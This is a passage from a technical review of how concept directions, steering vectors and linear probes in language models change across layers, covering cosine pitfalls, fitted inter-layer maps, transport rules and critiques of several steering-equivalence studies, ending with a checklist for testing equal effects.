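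A low cosine therefore doesn't prove that later layers removed the original direction. Suppose $v_{10}$ is (1, 0). If later layers add (0, 3), the new direction $v_{20}$ is (1, 3) and the original part is intact. If they add (−0.9, 0.3), $v_{20}$ is (0.1, 0.3) and nine tenths of the original part is gone. The cosine is 0.32 in both cases, but the ratio ($v_{20}$ · $v_{10}$)/‖$v_{10}$‖² is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

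Some directions keep their meaning over many layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of feature vectors, only a few of them active at a time. Starting from one feature at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B, the study found features in adjacent layers that had high cosine similarity with it. Those cosines are biased upwards because the study looked for the most similar feature at each layer. The steering result is better evidence. Adding the layer-28 vector at earlier layers had an effect about as strong as adding it at layer 28.

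*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 between three steering vectors for different prompt cues in Gemma-3-12B, although the vectors came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. Cosines this high would be surprising if the model's coordinates changed completely between those layers, unless a few outlier dimensions produced them.

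### What later layers change

Other evidence suggests that the coordinates drift from layer to layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues compared the covariance of activations at different layers of Pythia-12B. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those removed, the covariances were steadily less similar the further apart the layers were.

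*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate steering vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve its reasoning. The vectors worked about equally well at different layers. But when the researchers added one at an early layer and tracked the resulting change through the model, it did not turn into the vector they had trained for a later layer. They conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms.

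The vectors' effects were more alike by the end of the model. The researchers measured the average shift that each vector caused in the final layer's activations. These shifts had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, except for the shift from the last layer's vector, which had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the rest. Vectors from different layers can therefore push the final activations in similar directions even when the vectors themselves do not match.

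A low raw cosine shows that the concept's vector changed between layers, but it doesn't show the reason. The model may represent something different at the later layer, or it may represent the same concept, along with everything else, in new coordinates.

### How far do directions turn?

*Geometric Evolution Maps* has the largest set of direct measurements, covering 493 combinations of concept and model. For each combination, the study computed mean-difference directions from about 250 sentence pairs, plotted how well the two classes separate at each layer, and divided the curve into regions at its low points. It then compared the directions at the first and last layers of each region. The average absolute cosine was 0.285, and the cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%.

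Noise is unlikely to explain such low values. In seven models, directions computed from separate halves of the pairs had an average cosine of 0.970, although an eighth model, Gemma-2-2B, reached only 0.760. The study measured this at the layer with the best separation, and the direction at a region's first layer is probably noisier. But by Spearman's formula, noise alone would reduce the cosine of an unchanged direction to 0.285 only if the reliability at that first layer were about 0.08. The reliability would have to be even lower if the errors at the two layers are positively correlated, as they probably are when both directions come from the same sentences.

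The exact mean cosine depends on how the study divides the layers. Regions with more layers have lower cosines (correlation −0.53), and averaging over regions instead of combinations raises the mean from 0.285 to 0.342. The largest turn between two adjacent layers hardly depends on the number of layers in the region, and on average it corresponds to a cosine of 0.62.

Directions keep turning after the end of a region, although the study describes them as settled there. The average cosine between a region's last layer and the next layer was 0.828, a turn of about 34 degrees. The study also gives an average of 0.906, which is higher because it includes 493 regions that end at the model's final layer, where the calculation compares a direction with itself. Within regions, the average cosine between adjacent layers was about 0.7, so directions turn more slowly after a region than inside it. The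 study did not measure whether the directions persist to the output.

### Comparing relations within each layer

A second approach is to compute the cosines between several concepts' directions at layer 10, do the same at layer 20, and compare the two tables. This avoids comparing vectors from different layers.

Suppose the directions for two concepts are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) at layer 10, and (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) at layer 20. Both directions turn by 90 degrees between the layers, so each has a cosine of 0 with its layer 10 version. But the cosine between the two concepts is 0.8 at both layers. Rotating all the directions together does not change the cosines between them, and CKA is also unaffected by such a rotation.

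*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* found that, in four models, most steering directions turned almost completely within eight layers, but the relations between them were much more stable. The researchers built directions for risk-taking with nine methods in four families: instructions for a task, the model's own choices, descriptions of risk-taking people, and broad personality profiles. At each layer, they computed the absolute cosine between the directions for all 36 pairs of methods.

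The tables had the same block structure at every depth and in every model, with higher cosines within families of related methods than between them. The families a pair of directions came from explained 60% of the variation in the cosines, relative depth explained a further 4.5%, and the model explained 0.6%. However, cosines within some families rose over the first half of the model and then levelled off, while those between directions that change behaviour and directions that change self-reports stayed low throughout.

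Part of this stability may come from the prompts. Methods in the same family often use similar prompts, and similar prompts give similar directions at any layer, whether or not the model represents a common concept. A stricter test would build each direction from unrelated prompts.

The researchers also warn against averaging each direction over layers before comparing methods. Doing so changed their cosines by a factor of about eight, which they attribute to averaging nearly perpendicular vectors. But averaging need not change the cosine if both methods' directions rotate together between layers. In the example above, the averages over the two layers are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.7), and their cosine is still 0.8. Some of the researchers' cosines may have changed sign between layers, which can't be seen from absolute values.

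To compare two tables, one can correlate their entries, leaving out the diagonal and counting each pair once. Shuffling the concept names in one table gives the null baseline. Four concepts have only 24 orderings, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/24, or about 0.04. Nine concepts have 362,880 orderings, which allows much lower p-values.

### Fitting a map between two layers

A fitted map estimates how the coordinates change. The procedure starts with the same texts at both layers:

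1. Record the activations of *n* texts at layer 10 and at layer 20, and subtract each layer's mean. Call the results *xᵢ* and *yᵢ*.
2. Find the matrix *M* that makes *Mxᵢ* as close as possible to *yᵢ*, on average over the texts.
3. Check the prediction on texts that were not used in step 2.

*Least squares* allows any matrix and minimises the sum of ‖*yᵢ* − *Mxᵢ*‖². *Ridge regression* adds a penalty on large entries, which keeps the solution stable when there are few texts. With $C_{xx}$ as the average of *xᵢxᵢ*ᵀ and $C_{yx}$ as the average of *yᵢxᵢ*ᵀ, the ridge solution is

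$$M = C_{yx}\,(C_{xx} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

*Orthogonal Procrustes* minimises the same sum but allows only rotations and reflections. Its solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

$$C_{yx} = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad M = UV^\top$$

Dropping Σ discards all stretching. If the second coordinate grows tenfold between two layers and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the Procrustes solution is the identity matrix, which leaves every direction unchanged.

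The third option is to compute the map from the model itself. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one. It shows how a small change at layer 10 alters layer 20. It varies from text to text, so researchers average it:

$$J = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{20}}{\partial h_{10}}\right]$$

Regression and the Jacobian can disagree because regression relies on correlations. Suppose two coordinates are always equal in ordinary text, and a later layer writes three times the first into a third coordinate. Ridge regression with a small penalty splits the weight evenly between the two, giving each about 1.5, while the Jacobian gives 3 and 0. Regression would therefore wrongly predict that steering along the second coordinate changes the third. However, the Jacobian describes only small changes, and steering vectors are often large.

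Fitted maps between layers became common with the *tuned lens* of Belrose and colleagues. An earlier method, the logit lens, applied the model's output matrix directly to a middle layer's activations to see which token the model was about to predict. This often worked poorly because the middle layers use somewhat different coordinates, a problem that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* calls representational drift. The tuned lens first applies a learned matrix and offset, with a separate pair for each layer:

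$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, and $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are trained so that the predicted probabilities match those at the model's output. The tuned lens is less suitable for carrying concept directions between layers because this objective doesn't penalize losing information irrelevant to predicting the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the lens is designed to show what a model is likely to predict, not what it is computing.

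### Steering vectors and probes need different rules

Suppose a map describes the change between layers exactly, so that *h*′ = *Mh*, and *M* is invertible. Steering adds *αv* to the earlier activation. At the later layer this becomes

$$M(h + \alpha v) = h' + \alpha Mv$$

The steering vector to use there is *Mv*. An offset in the map would make no difference, because it would be the same with and without steering.

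A probe has to give the same score at both layers. Since *h* = *M*⁻¹*h*′,

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot M^{-1}h' = (M^{-\top}w) \cdot h'$$

The correct probe is therefore *M*⁻ᵀ*w*, where *M*⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of *M*. An offset in the map would change only the probe's constant term.

Suppose *M* = diag(1, 10), which multiplies the second coordinate by 10, and the steering vector *v* and the probe *w* are both (1, 1) at the first layer. The steering vector becomes (1, 10), because the same change is now ten times as large in the second coordinate. The probe becomes (1, 0.1), because it has to give that coordinate a tenth of the weight. Their cosine falls from 1 to 2/10.1, or about 0.20.

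Mean differences follow the rule for steering vectors, since they are differences between activations. Fisher discriminants follow the rule for probes. If the within-class covariance is Σ at the first layer, it is *M*Σ*M*ᵀ at the second, and

$$(M\Sigma M^\top)^{-1}M\delta = M^{-\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

A study that maps a probe with *M* instead of *M*⁻ᵀ can therefore report a large change when nothing changed. In the example, it would compare (1, 10) with the correct probe, (1, 0.1), and get a cosine similarity of 0.20. For a rotation, *M*⁻ᵀ equals *M*, so both give the same result.

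The inverse is often unstable, and it does not exist if the two spaces have different widths. Sadeghi and Becker, who carried directions between separate models, avoided the inverse by fitting a second ridge map in the reverse direction and using its transpose for probes. The Jacobian can also carry probes backwards without an inverse, since a probe *w* at the later layer corresponds to *J*ᵀ*w* at the earlier one.

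Comparing the carried direction with the one found at the later layer gives a mapped cosine, which is most informative alongside the raw one.

| Raw cosine | Mapped cosine | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The direction and the coordinates around it changed little |
| Low | High | The concept moved in the way the map predicts from other texts |
| Low | Low | The concept changed differently from the rest, or the map or the directions are too noisy |
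| High | Low | The map is poor for this concept, perhaps because the texts used to fit it rarely vary in it |

### How a flexible map can manufacture agreement

Suppose a researcher fits *M* by least squares on the same 200 labelled texts used to compute the concept directions, in a model with 4,096 coordinates. Because there are fewer texts than coordinates, *M* can send every *xᵢ* exactly to its *yᵢ*. It then also sends the class means at layer 10 to those at layer 20, so the cosine between the mapped layer 10 mean difference and the layer 20 mean difference is 1. This would happen even if the activations at layer 20 were random numbers.

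*Model stitching* has a similar problem. It connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, then tests how well the combined network performs. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak warned in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) that a powerful enough connecting layer could learn to turn any representation into any other, so they allowed only simple connecting layers.

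Even simple connections between networks can be misleading. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected a late layer of one small image classifier to a much earlier layer of another and found that the combined network could reach high accuracy. They suspect that the connecting layer produces activations that differ from the second network's usual ones but happen to give similar results. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) makes the related point that a connection can succeed by producing only a small set of activations sufficient for the task, so its success does not prove that the two networks perform the task in the same way.

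This risk depends on what the map is trained to match. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes matching the activations directly from training the map on the network's final performance. For claims about directions, matching activations is the safer choice, since a map that must reproduce them has less freedom to find substitutes. Four further controls help to rule out manufactured agreement:

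- **Neutral text.** Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps on general text without concept labels, so the map cannot learn to match the two directions being compared. The text must still vary in the concept, or the map will contain no information about it.
- **Held-out concepts.** Fit the map using some concepts and test it on others. This also matters for rotations, because a rotation can send any ten perpendicular directions to any other ten.
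- **Shuffled pairs.** Pair each text's activation at one layer with a different text's activation at the other, refit the map and repeat the comparison. If the agreement survives, it does not depend on the correspondence between texts.
- **Simpler maps.** Compare the result with a rotation, a single scaling factor and a constant prediction. A flexible map should do better than these on held-out data.

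In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used two of these controls. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B to report whether someone had added a concept vector to its activations. They then added vectors at layer 28 and measured the resulting change at layer 41. They fitted a matrix and offset by least squares on 140 concepts, and this map predicted the change for 28 held-out concepts with an average cosine of 0.85. Multiplying the original vector by a constant gave an average cosine of 0.44, so the intervening layers did more than rescale it.

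The held-out test was essential because the matrix has about 13 million entries, and 140 examples cannot determine them all. But much of the map's success may come from a component that all the changes share. In another test, the changes for 18 held-out concepts had a cosine of about 0.75 with the average change for the training concepts, so predicting that average every time should score about 0.75. Fonseca Rivera and Africa report only 0.31 for a constant prediction, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. If 0.75 is the right baseline, the map improves on it by only 0.10.

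They also added the predicted change directly at layer 41, skipping the layers in between. The model's probability of reporting an injection was 0.503, compared with 0.502 after ordinary steering at layer 28. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave only 0.326, about the same as random noise, so it was the wrong vector to use at that layer. Adding the average change alone would show whether the effect also depends on the part of the change specific to each concept.

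### Is a rotation enough?

Two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and an overall scaling exactly when their tables of dot products are proportional. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use this fact to connect comparing the tables with fitting a map between the sets. If the relations between concepts are the same in two layers, a single rotation can map every concept's direction in one layer to its direction in the other.

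One study tested whether a rotation can map word directions between separately trained language models. For each word, the researchers used the Jacobian to find the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words, then used it to map the directions for 300 other words, none sharing a stem with the first set, into a second model. They steered the second model with each mapped direction and with that model's own direction for the same word, and compared the effects on about 2,500 other words.

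| Map | Rank correlation in the middle layers | In late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation with separate rescaling in each model | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled pairs | 0 or below | 0 or below |

These figures are averages over 56 pairs of models from different families. The rotation achieved 92% of the ridge map's correlation, and allowing the axes to stretch closed most of the remaining gap. The shuffled result shows that the fitting procedure alone does not produce correlations this high.

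A rotation can perform nearly as well as the best linear map and still transfer directions poorly. When Murphy and Brostow transferred directions between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text, the rotation achieved about 85% of the ridge map's effect, but only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction.

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) found in *Atlas-Alignment* that rotations can outperform more flexible maps. They fitted five kinds of map between language models on 500,000 unlabelled text sequences. Orthogonal Procrustes was better than the others, including linear regression, at finding features related to a concept and at steering.

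Both studies compared separate models, which do not share coordinates. Two layers of the same model share a residual stream, so a comparison of maps between them should also include the identity map, which leaves every activation unchanged. If a fitted map does not predict held-out activations better than the identity map, there is little reason to prefer the mapped cosine to the raw one.

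## Do directions that point the same way have the same effect?

Later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others, so perpendicular steering vectors can have the same effect on a model's output and nearly parallel ones can have different effects.

### The first-order effect of a vector

Let *o*(*h*) be the logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token when the activation is *h*. If steering adds a small multiple of *v*, then

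$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha Jv$$

where *J* is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation. Two vectors *u* and *v* have the same first-order effect if *J*(*u* − *v*) = 0. Their difference then lies in the *null space* of *J*, which contains every vector that *J* sends to zero.

For a single score, such as the logit of "good" minus the logit of "bad", *J* reduces to one row, the gradient *g*. The effect of *v* on the score is *g* · *v*.

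| Gradient | Two steering vectors | Cosine | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) and (1, 3) | 0.32 | 2 and 2 |
| (1, 50) | (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | 0.98 | 6 and −4 |

In the first row, the score doesn't depend on the second coordinate, so the vectors have the same effect even though they are 72 degrees apart. In the second row, the score is 50 times as sensitive to the second coordinate as to the first, so a small difference in the second coordinate reverses the effect.

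The vectors in the first row have different lengths. If both had length 1, their effects would be 2 and 0.63. The effect of a unit vector is the length of *g* times the vector's cosine with *g*, so a vector with a large component in the null space has to be longer to have the same effect.

When there are many outputs, we can compare *Ju* and *Jv*, where *J* is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the activations. Their cosine equals the cosine between *u* and *v* under the inner product *G* = *J*ᵀ*J*, so the model determines the coordinates. But *J* changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors that have the same effect on one text may have different effects on another.

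### Is a steering vector unique?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering experiments can't single out one vector as the model's representation of a concept, because adding any vector from the null space of *J* to a steering vector doesn't change its first-order effect. This is correct if *J* has a nonzero null space, but it may not have one, since it has many more rows than columns. The added vector would also have to lie in the null space for every prompt to leave the effect unchanged across prompts. Directions that affect the output only weakly are more plausible.

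They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, such as formality and sentiment. For each trait, they computed a mean difference *v* from 50 pairs of prompts at the middle layer. They then steered with *v* alone and with *v* plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1, and had classifiers score the outputs for 100 test prompts. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's *d*, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, and treated the effects as equivalent if *d* was below 0.2. With ten random vectors per trait, *d* averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen.

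These values may be low only because the added vector was short. The paper doesn't give the length of *v*, but if *v* had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by only about 6 degrees. In a second test with 50 random vectors per trait, the average was above the threshold in three of the ten combinations of trait and model, at between 0.24 and 0.29.

An appendix measures how far steering with *v* moves the logits, and how much further they move after adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length. For formality in Llama, these distances were 119 and 64. Across all traits and both models, the second distance was 54% to 105% of the first. That distance would be 0 if the perpendicular vector were in the null space, so these random vectors change the output considerably.

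Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, dividing the second distance by the distance between the logits under *v* and under an unrelated random vector of the same length. The ratio ranged from 0.47 to 0.73, which they interpret as evidence that perpendicular additions disturb the model less than random directions do. But the design alone would produce a ratio below 1. Suppose *v* moves the logits by *a*, and a random vector moves them by *b* in an unrelated direction. Adding the random vector to *v* changes the logits by *b*, while replacing *v* with it changes them by √(*a*² + *b*²). This formula reproduces all ten reported distances to within 15%.

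The estimate of the null space's size has a similar problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions along which activations varied over 200 prompts and found 57 to 63 in Llama, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. This count describes the activations rather than *J*, and they acknowledge they did not check whether the two agree. With 200 prompts, the activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 3,897 dimensions would have counted as null in any model of this width.

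Their most striking result is for sentiment in Llama, where the mean difference and the first principal component of the activations had a cosine of −0.54, yet the classifier scores of the steered text differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Vectors with a negative cosine can have the same effect. For example, (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, but both have an effect of 1 if the gradient is (1, 0). The scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the sentiment, and none of the paper's tables compares the scores of steered and unsteered text.

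Reversing the principal component, whose sign is arbitrary, would have been an easy way to check whether it was steering sentiment. If the scores had still matched, it was not. The comparison is also imprecise. If it used 100 prompts per vector, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.1 to 0.5.

The experiments support a weaker claim, that most random additions to a steering vector barely change the output of a classifier for one trait. This is expected in 4,096 dimensions, where a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the trait's gradient.

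### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors that make a model write code

An informal experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model whose activations have 2,048 coordinates, gives a clearer example of perpendicular vectors with similar effects. The first vector, at layer 8, made the model answer requests with code. A second trained vector was perpendicular to the first but produced nearly the same average activation at layer 16. A third was perpendicular to both, and so on. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python.

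They can't all be close to one "write code" direction. Bessel's inequality says that for perpendicular unit vectors *e*₁, …, *eₙ* and any unit vector *g*,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (e_i \cdot g)^2 \le 1$$

The squared cosines between *g* and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors sum to at most 1. If *n* such vectors each have a cosine of at least *c* with *g*, the sum is at least *nc*², so *n* can be at most 1/*c*². For example, no more than 11 perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with *g*. If 800 perpendicular vectors all have the same cosine with *g*, that cosine can be at most 0.035, which is only 1.6 times the standard deviation for random directions in this model.

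Length could make up some of the difference. The original vector had length 7, and the later ones had lengths up to about 20. If only *g* · *v* matters, a vector of length 20 whose cosine with *g* is 0.035 has the same effect as one of length 7 whose cosine is 0.10. So if the linear explanation is right, even the original vector was almost perpendicular to *g*, and a vector along *g* would produce code at a length of only 0.7.

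The linear explanation also predicts that an average of these vectors should have as large an effect as a single vector, because the effect of an average would be the average of the effects. But the average of the first two vectors produced code only some of the time, and with the average of the first 20, the model refused the request as it normally would. Averages worked again after they were rescaled to the length of a single vector. Nonlinearity must therefore play a part.

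The vectors may start code in different ways, perhaps by promoting different opening words. The target would then be a subspace of *k* dimensions instead of a single direction, and the limit would rise to *k*/*c*². Ten dimensions and a cosine of 0.1 would allow 1,000 perpendicular vectors. Alternatively, such long vectors may push the activations outside their normal range, where *J* no longer describes the response. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

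### Perpendicular directions can still interact

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for directions that control whether a model refuses a request. They found entire *cones* of such directions. A cone contains every weighted sum of several perpendicular vectors in which no weight is negative.

A small cone doesn't prove that a model has several mechanisms. Three perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.58 with the same gradient. Every direction in their cone then has a cosine of at least 0.58 with that gradient, so all of them would steer the model through one sensitive direction.

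Wollschläger and colleagues therefore use a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions are independent if removing one from the activations doesn't change how closely the activations align with the other at any layer. Perpendicular directions can fail this test. For example, if *p* = (1, 0), *q* = (0, 1) and the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, the activation (2, 1) becomes (2, 2). Removing *p* first changes the activation to (0, 1), which the layer leaves unchanged, so its component along *q* is 1 instead of 2.

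To first order, removing *p* leaves the component along *q* in the later layer unchanged if *q* · *Jp* = 0, where *J* is now the Jacobian from one layer to the next. A cosine of 0 between *p* and *q* means only that *q* · *p* = 0. Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular refusal directions can fail the first condition, but they also found several directions that meet it.

### Probing and steering at equal side effects

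Comparing two vectors at the same length can be unfair, because one may disturb the model much more than the other. The length of a probe's weight vector is especially uninformative because, as Yao and colleagues also point out, probe weights and steering vectors transform differently when the coordinates change. If all activations double in size, the steering vector must double to have the same effect, while the probe's weights must halve to give the same output. The cosine between the two stays the same, but weights that were the right length for steering would now be a quarter of the length needed.

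Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing directions at the same side effect. They measured how much each direction changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For small changes, this side effect is

$$K \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top F v$$

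where the matrix *F* records how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Fixing *K* determines the strength α, and the steering effect becomes

$$S \approx \sqrt{2K}\;\frac{g \cdot v}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}$$

Rescaling *v* no longer affects *S*, nor does adding a component that leaves both the behaviour and the neutral text unchanged. Adding a component that changes only the neutral text lowers *S*.

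One study compared directions ranging from a nearly unpenalised discriminant to the mean difference, steering with each at six strengths and interpolating its effect to the same *K*. In a sweep over three models, two concepts and ten depths, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did in 59 of 60 cases. In 55 of these, the range of near-optimal steering directions did not overlap with the range of near-optimal probes. The cases are not independent, since they all come from the same three models and two datasets.

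The amount of steering effect that a good probe loses varies more. For truthfulness, the loss was large in all three models. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference when the probe's inputs were long review excerpts and the steering prompts were short. When Sadeghi and Becker used the short prompts for both, a direction near the probe end of the range had 22–54% of the mean difference's effect, compared with 76–100% in the first setup.

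The angle to the mean difference explains much of this. If only the part of a vector along the mean difference changes the behaviour, the vector's relative effect is its cosine with the mean difference, multiplied by how much more strongly it can be applied before reaching the same *K*. This prediction correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00 over the range of directions.

It predicted the size of the effects in Gemma less well. For truthfulness, it predicted that a direction near the best probe would have 33% of the mean difference's effect, but the direction had 64%. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's mean difference that neither detects the concept nor steers the model. Such a component lowers the mean difference's cosine with every other vector without changing their effects, as the second coordinate does in the first example above.

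An inert component could also explain why vectors with a negative cosine sometimes change the model's behavior in the same way. Sadeghi and Becker computed directions that make models more likely to answer "I don't know", and used fitted maps to transfer them between models. After transfer to Gemma, Qwen's direction had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own, but it still increased abstention by 7 percentage points on questions where Gemma was wrong and its answers were inconsistent. With side effects held equal, Gemma's own direction increased abstention by 18 points and a random direction by 1. The random control makes this stronger evidence than the pair with a cosine of −0.54 in Llama, although Sadeghi and Becker did not test the reversed vector.

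Probes for truthfulness and sentiment transferred between models better than steering vectors did when each was moved with the appropriate transport rule. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe's in 11 of 12 comparisons. But AUROC hardly falls when very well separated classes move closer together. When Sadeghi and Becker converted AUROC to a measure of class separation, the probes kept 65% to 79%, more than steering in 9 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. Some of the loss may also come from the maps, which fit text about the concepts less well than neutral text.

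### Can cosine predict whether steering transfers?

Zeng and colleagues compared cosine similarity with steering success in three models that generate both text and images. They computed vectors for concepts such as emotion, age and size from one type of data and used them to steer outputs of the other type. A language model judged whether the steered or the unsteered output showed more of the concept. They measured success by *recovery*, the transferred vector's score divided by the score of a vector computed from the target type.

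Across 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was 0.38. The ordinary correlation was 0.22, so a linear relationship would explain only 5% of the variation. The rank correlation was much higher, at 0.76, when text vectors steered images in UniAR. Luo and colleagues found an even closer link in *SteerCheck*, but they compared sign-flipped versions of a single direction.

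In Emu3.5, the text and image vectors had cosines near 0 for every concept except colour. The text vectors still steered images at least as well as the image vectors did on average, with a recovery of 1.10. However, recovery is calculated by dividing by the image vectors' score, so a low score inflates it. The image vectors scored only 0.44 in Emu3.5, compared with 0.83 in UniAR.

Recovery also depends on which type of data the vector came from. For size, it averaged 1.12 from text to images but only 0.32 from images to text, although the cosine between the two vectors is the same in both cases. Not every vector passed the test, and those for left and right failed in nearly all settings. But Zeng and colleagues gave each vector its own range of strengths, and transferred vectors generally needed higher ones, so equal recovery doesn't mean that vectors of the same length have equal effects.

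*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* seems to show an even weaker link between cosine and effect. Its vectors are meant to make a model acknowledge a cue in the prompt, such as a professor's suggested answer. In Gemma-3-12B, the vector from BBH increased acknowledgement on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, even though its cosine with the MMLU vector was 0.04. In Qwen-3.5-9B, vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering had almost no effect on two of the three datasets.

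The study also used gradient descent to find vectors that make the model produce sentences acknowledging the cue. These vectors were nearly perpendicular to the mean differences, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04, and the study describes the effects of the two as comparable. But it computed these cosines on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the mean difference changed Gemma-3-12B's acknowledgement rate by only 0.06, with a 90% margin of 0.09, so both effects there could be close to zero.

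The effect on MMLU was clear, but it hardly depended on the vector. Vectors from all four construction methods increased acknowledgement by 0.24 to 0.28. With the mean-difference vector, the increase was 0.28, 0.26 and 0.28 at steering strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, whereas a first-order effect would have tripled over that range. These strengths look very small for this model. At layer 21, Sadeghi and Becker measured typical activation lengths of about 40,000 and steered with vectors about 400 long. The MMLU vector was at layer 10, where activations may be shorter.

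The effect may have saturated at the lowest strength, any small disturbance might increase acknowledgement on MMLU, or the steered and unsteered runs might have differed in some other way. Steering with random vectors would help distinguish these explanations, but it is not among the study's listed experiments. Without that control, these results are weak evidence that unrelated directions have the same specific effect.

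### How to test for equal effects

Several of these studies leave out a control that would have made their results much easier to interpret. A fair test of whether two directions are functionally equivalent needs the following:

1. **An effect to compare.** Steer with each vector separately and compare the output with unsteered text. Then reverse each vector, which should reverse the effect if the strength is low enough for *J* to describe the response.
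2. **Matched side effects.** Choose strengths that change unrelated text by the same amount, and repeat the comparison at several levels. Sadeghi and Becker checked their results at a quarter to four times the main level. Equal disturbance of neutral text doesn't guarantee equal disturbance of the task, so check the quality of the answers as well.
3. **Random directions.** Steer with random vectors at the same side effect. In Sadeghi and Becker's test of abstention on inconsistent errors, random directions produced increases of 7, 9 and 1 percentage points in the three models, compared with 44, 30 and 18 for the models' own directions. An increase of 8 points in the second model would therefore mean very little. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) also includes directions from shuffled labels, and scores every direction both as a probe and as a steering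 vector.
4. **Positive and negative controls.** Compute the same direction from two separate halves of the data and check that the test finds the two equivalent. Then turn one of them by 60 degrees towards a random direction and check that the test detects the loss. A test that calls both pairs equivalent is not sensitive enough.
5. **A margin and enough prompts.** Run an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations and independent outputs, it takes about 430 prompts per vector to have an 80% chance of confirming that two identical effects are equivalent.
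6. **Agreement on individual prompts.** Two vectors can have the same average effect by changing different answers, as Braun and colleagues found with different prompt formats. Correlating the two vectors' effects over prompts reveals this, provided that the comparison also measures how well each vector's effects agree with themselves when the model generates new outputs.
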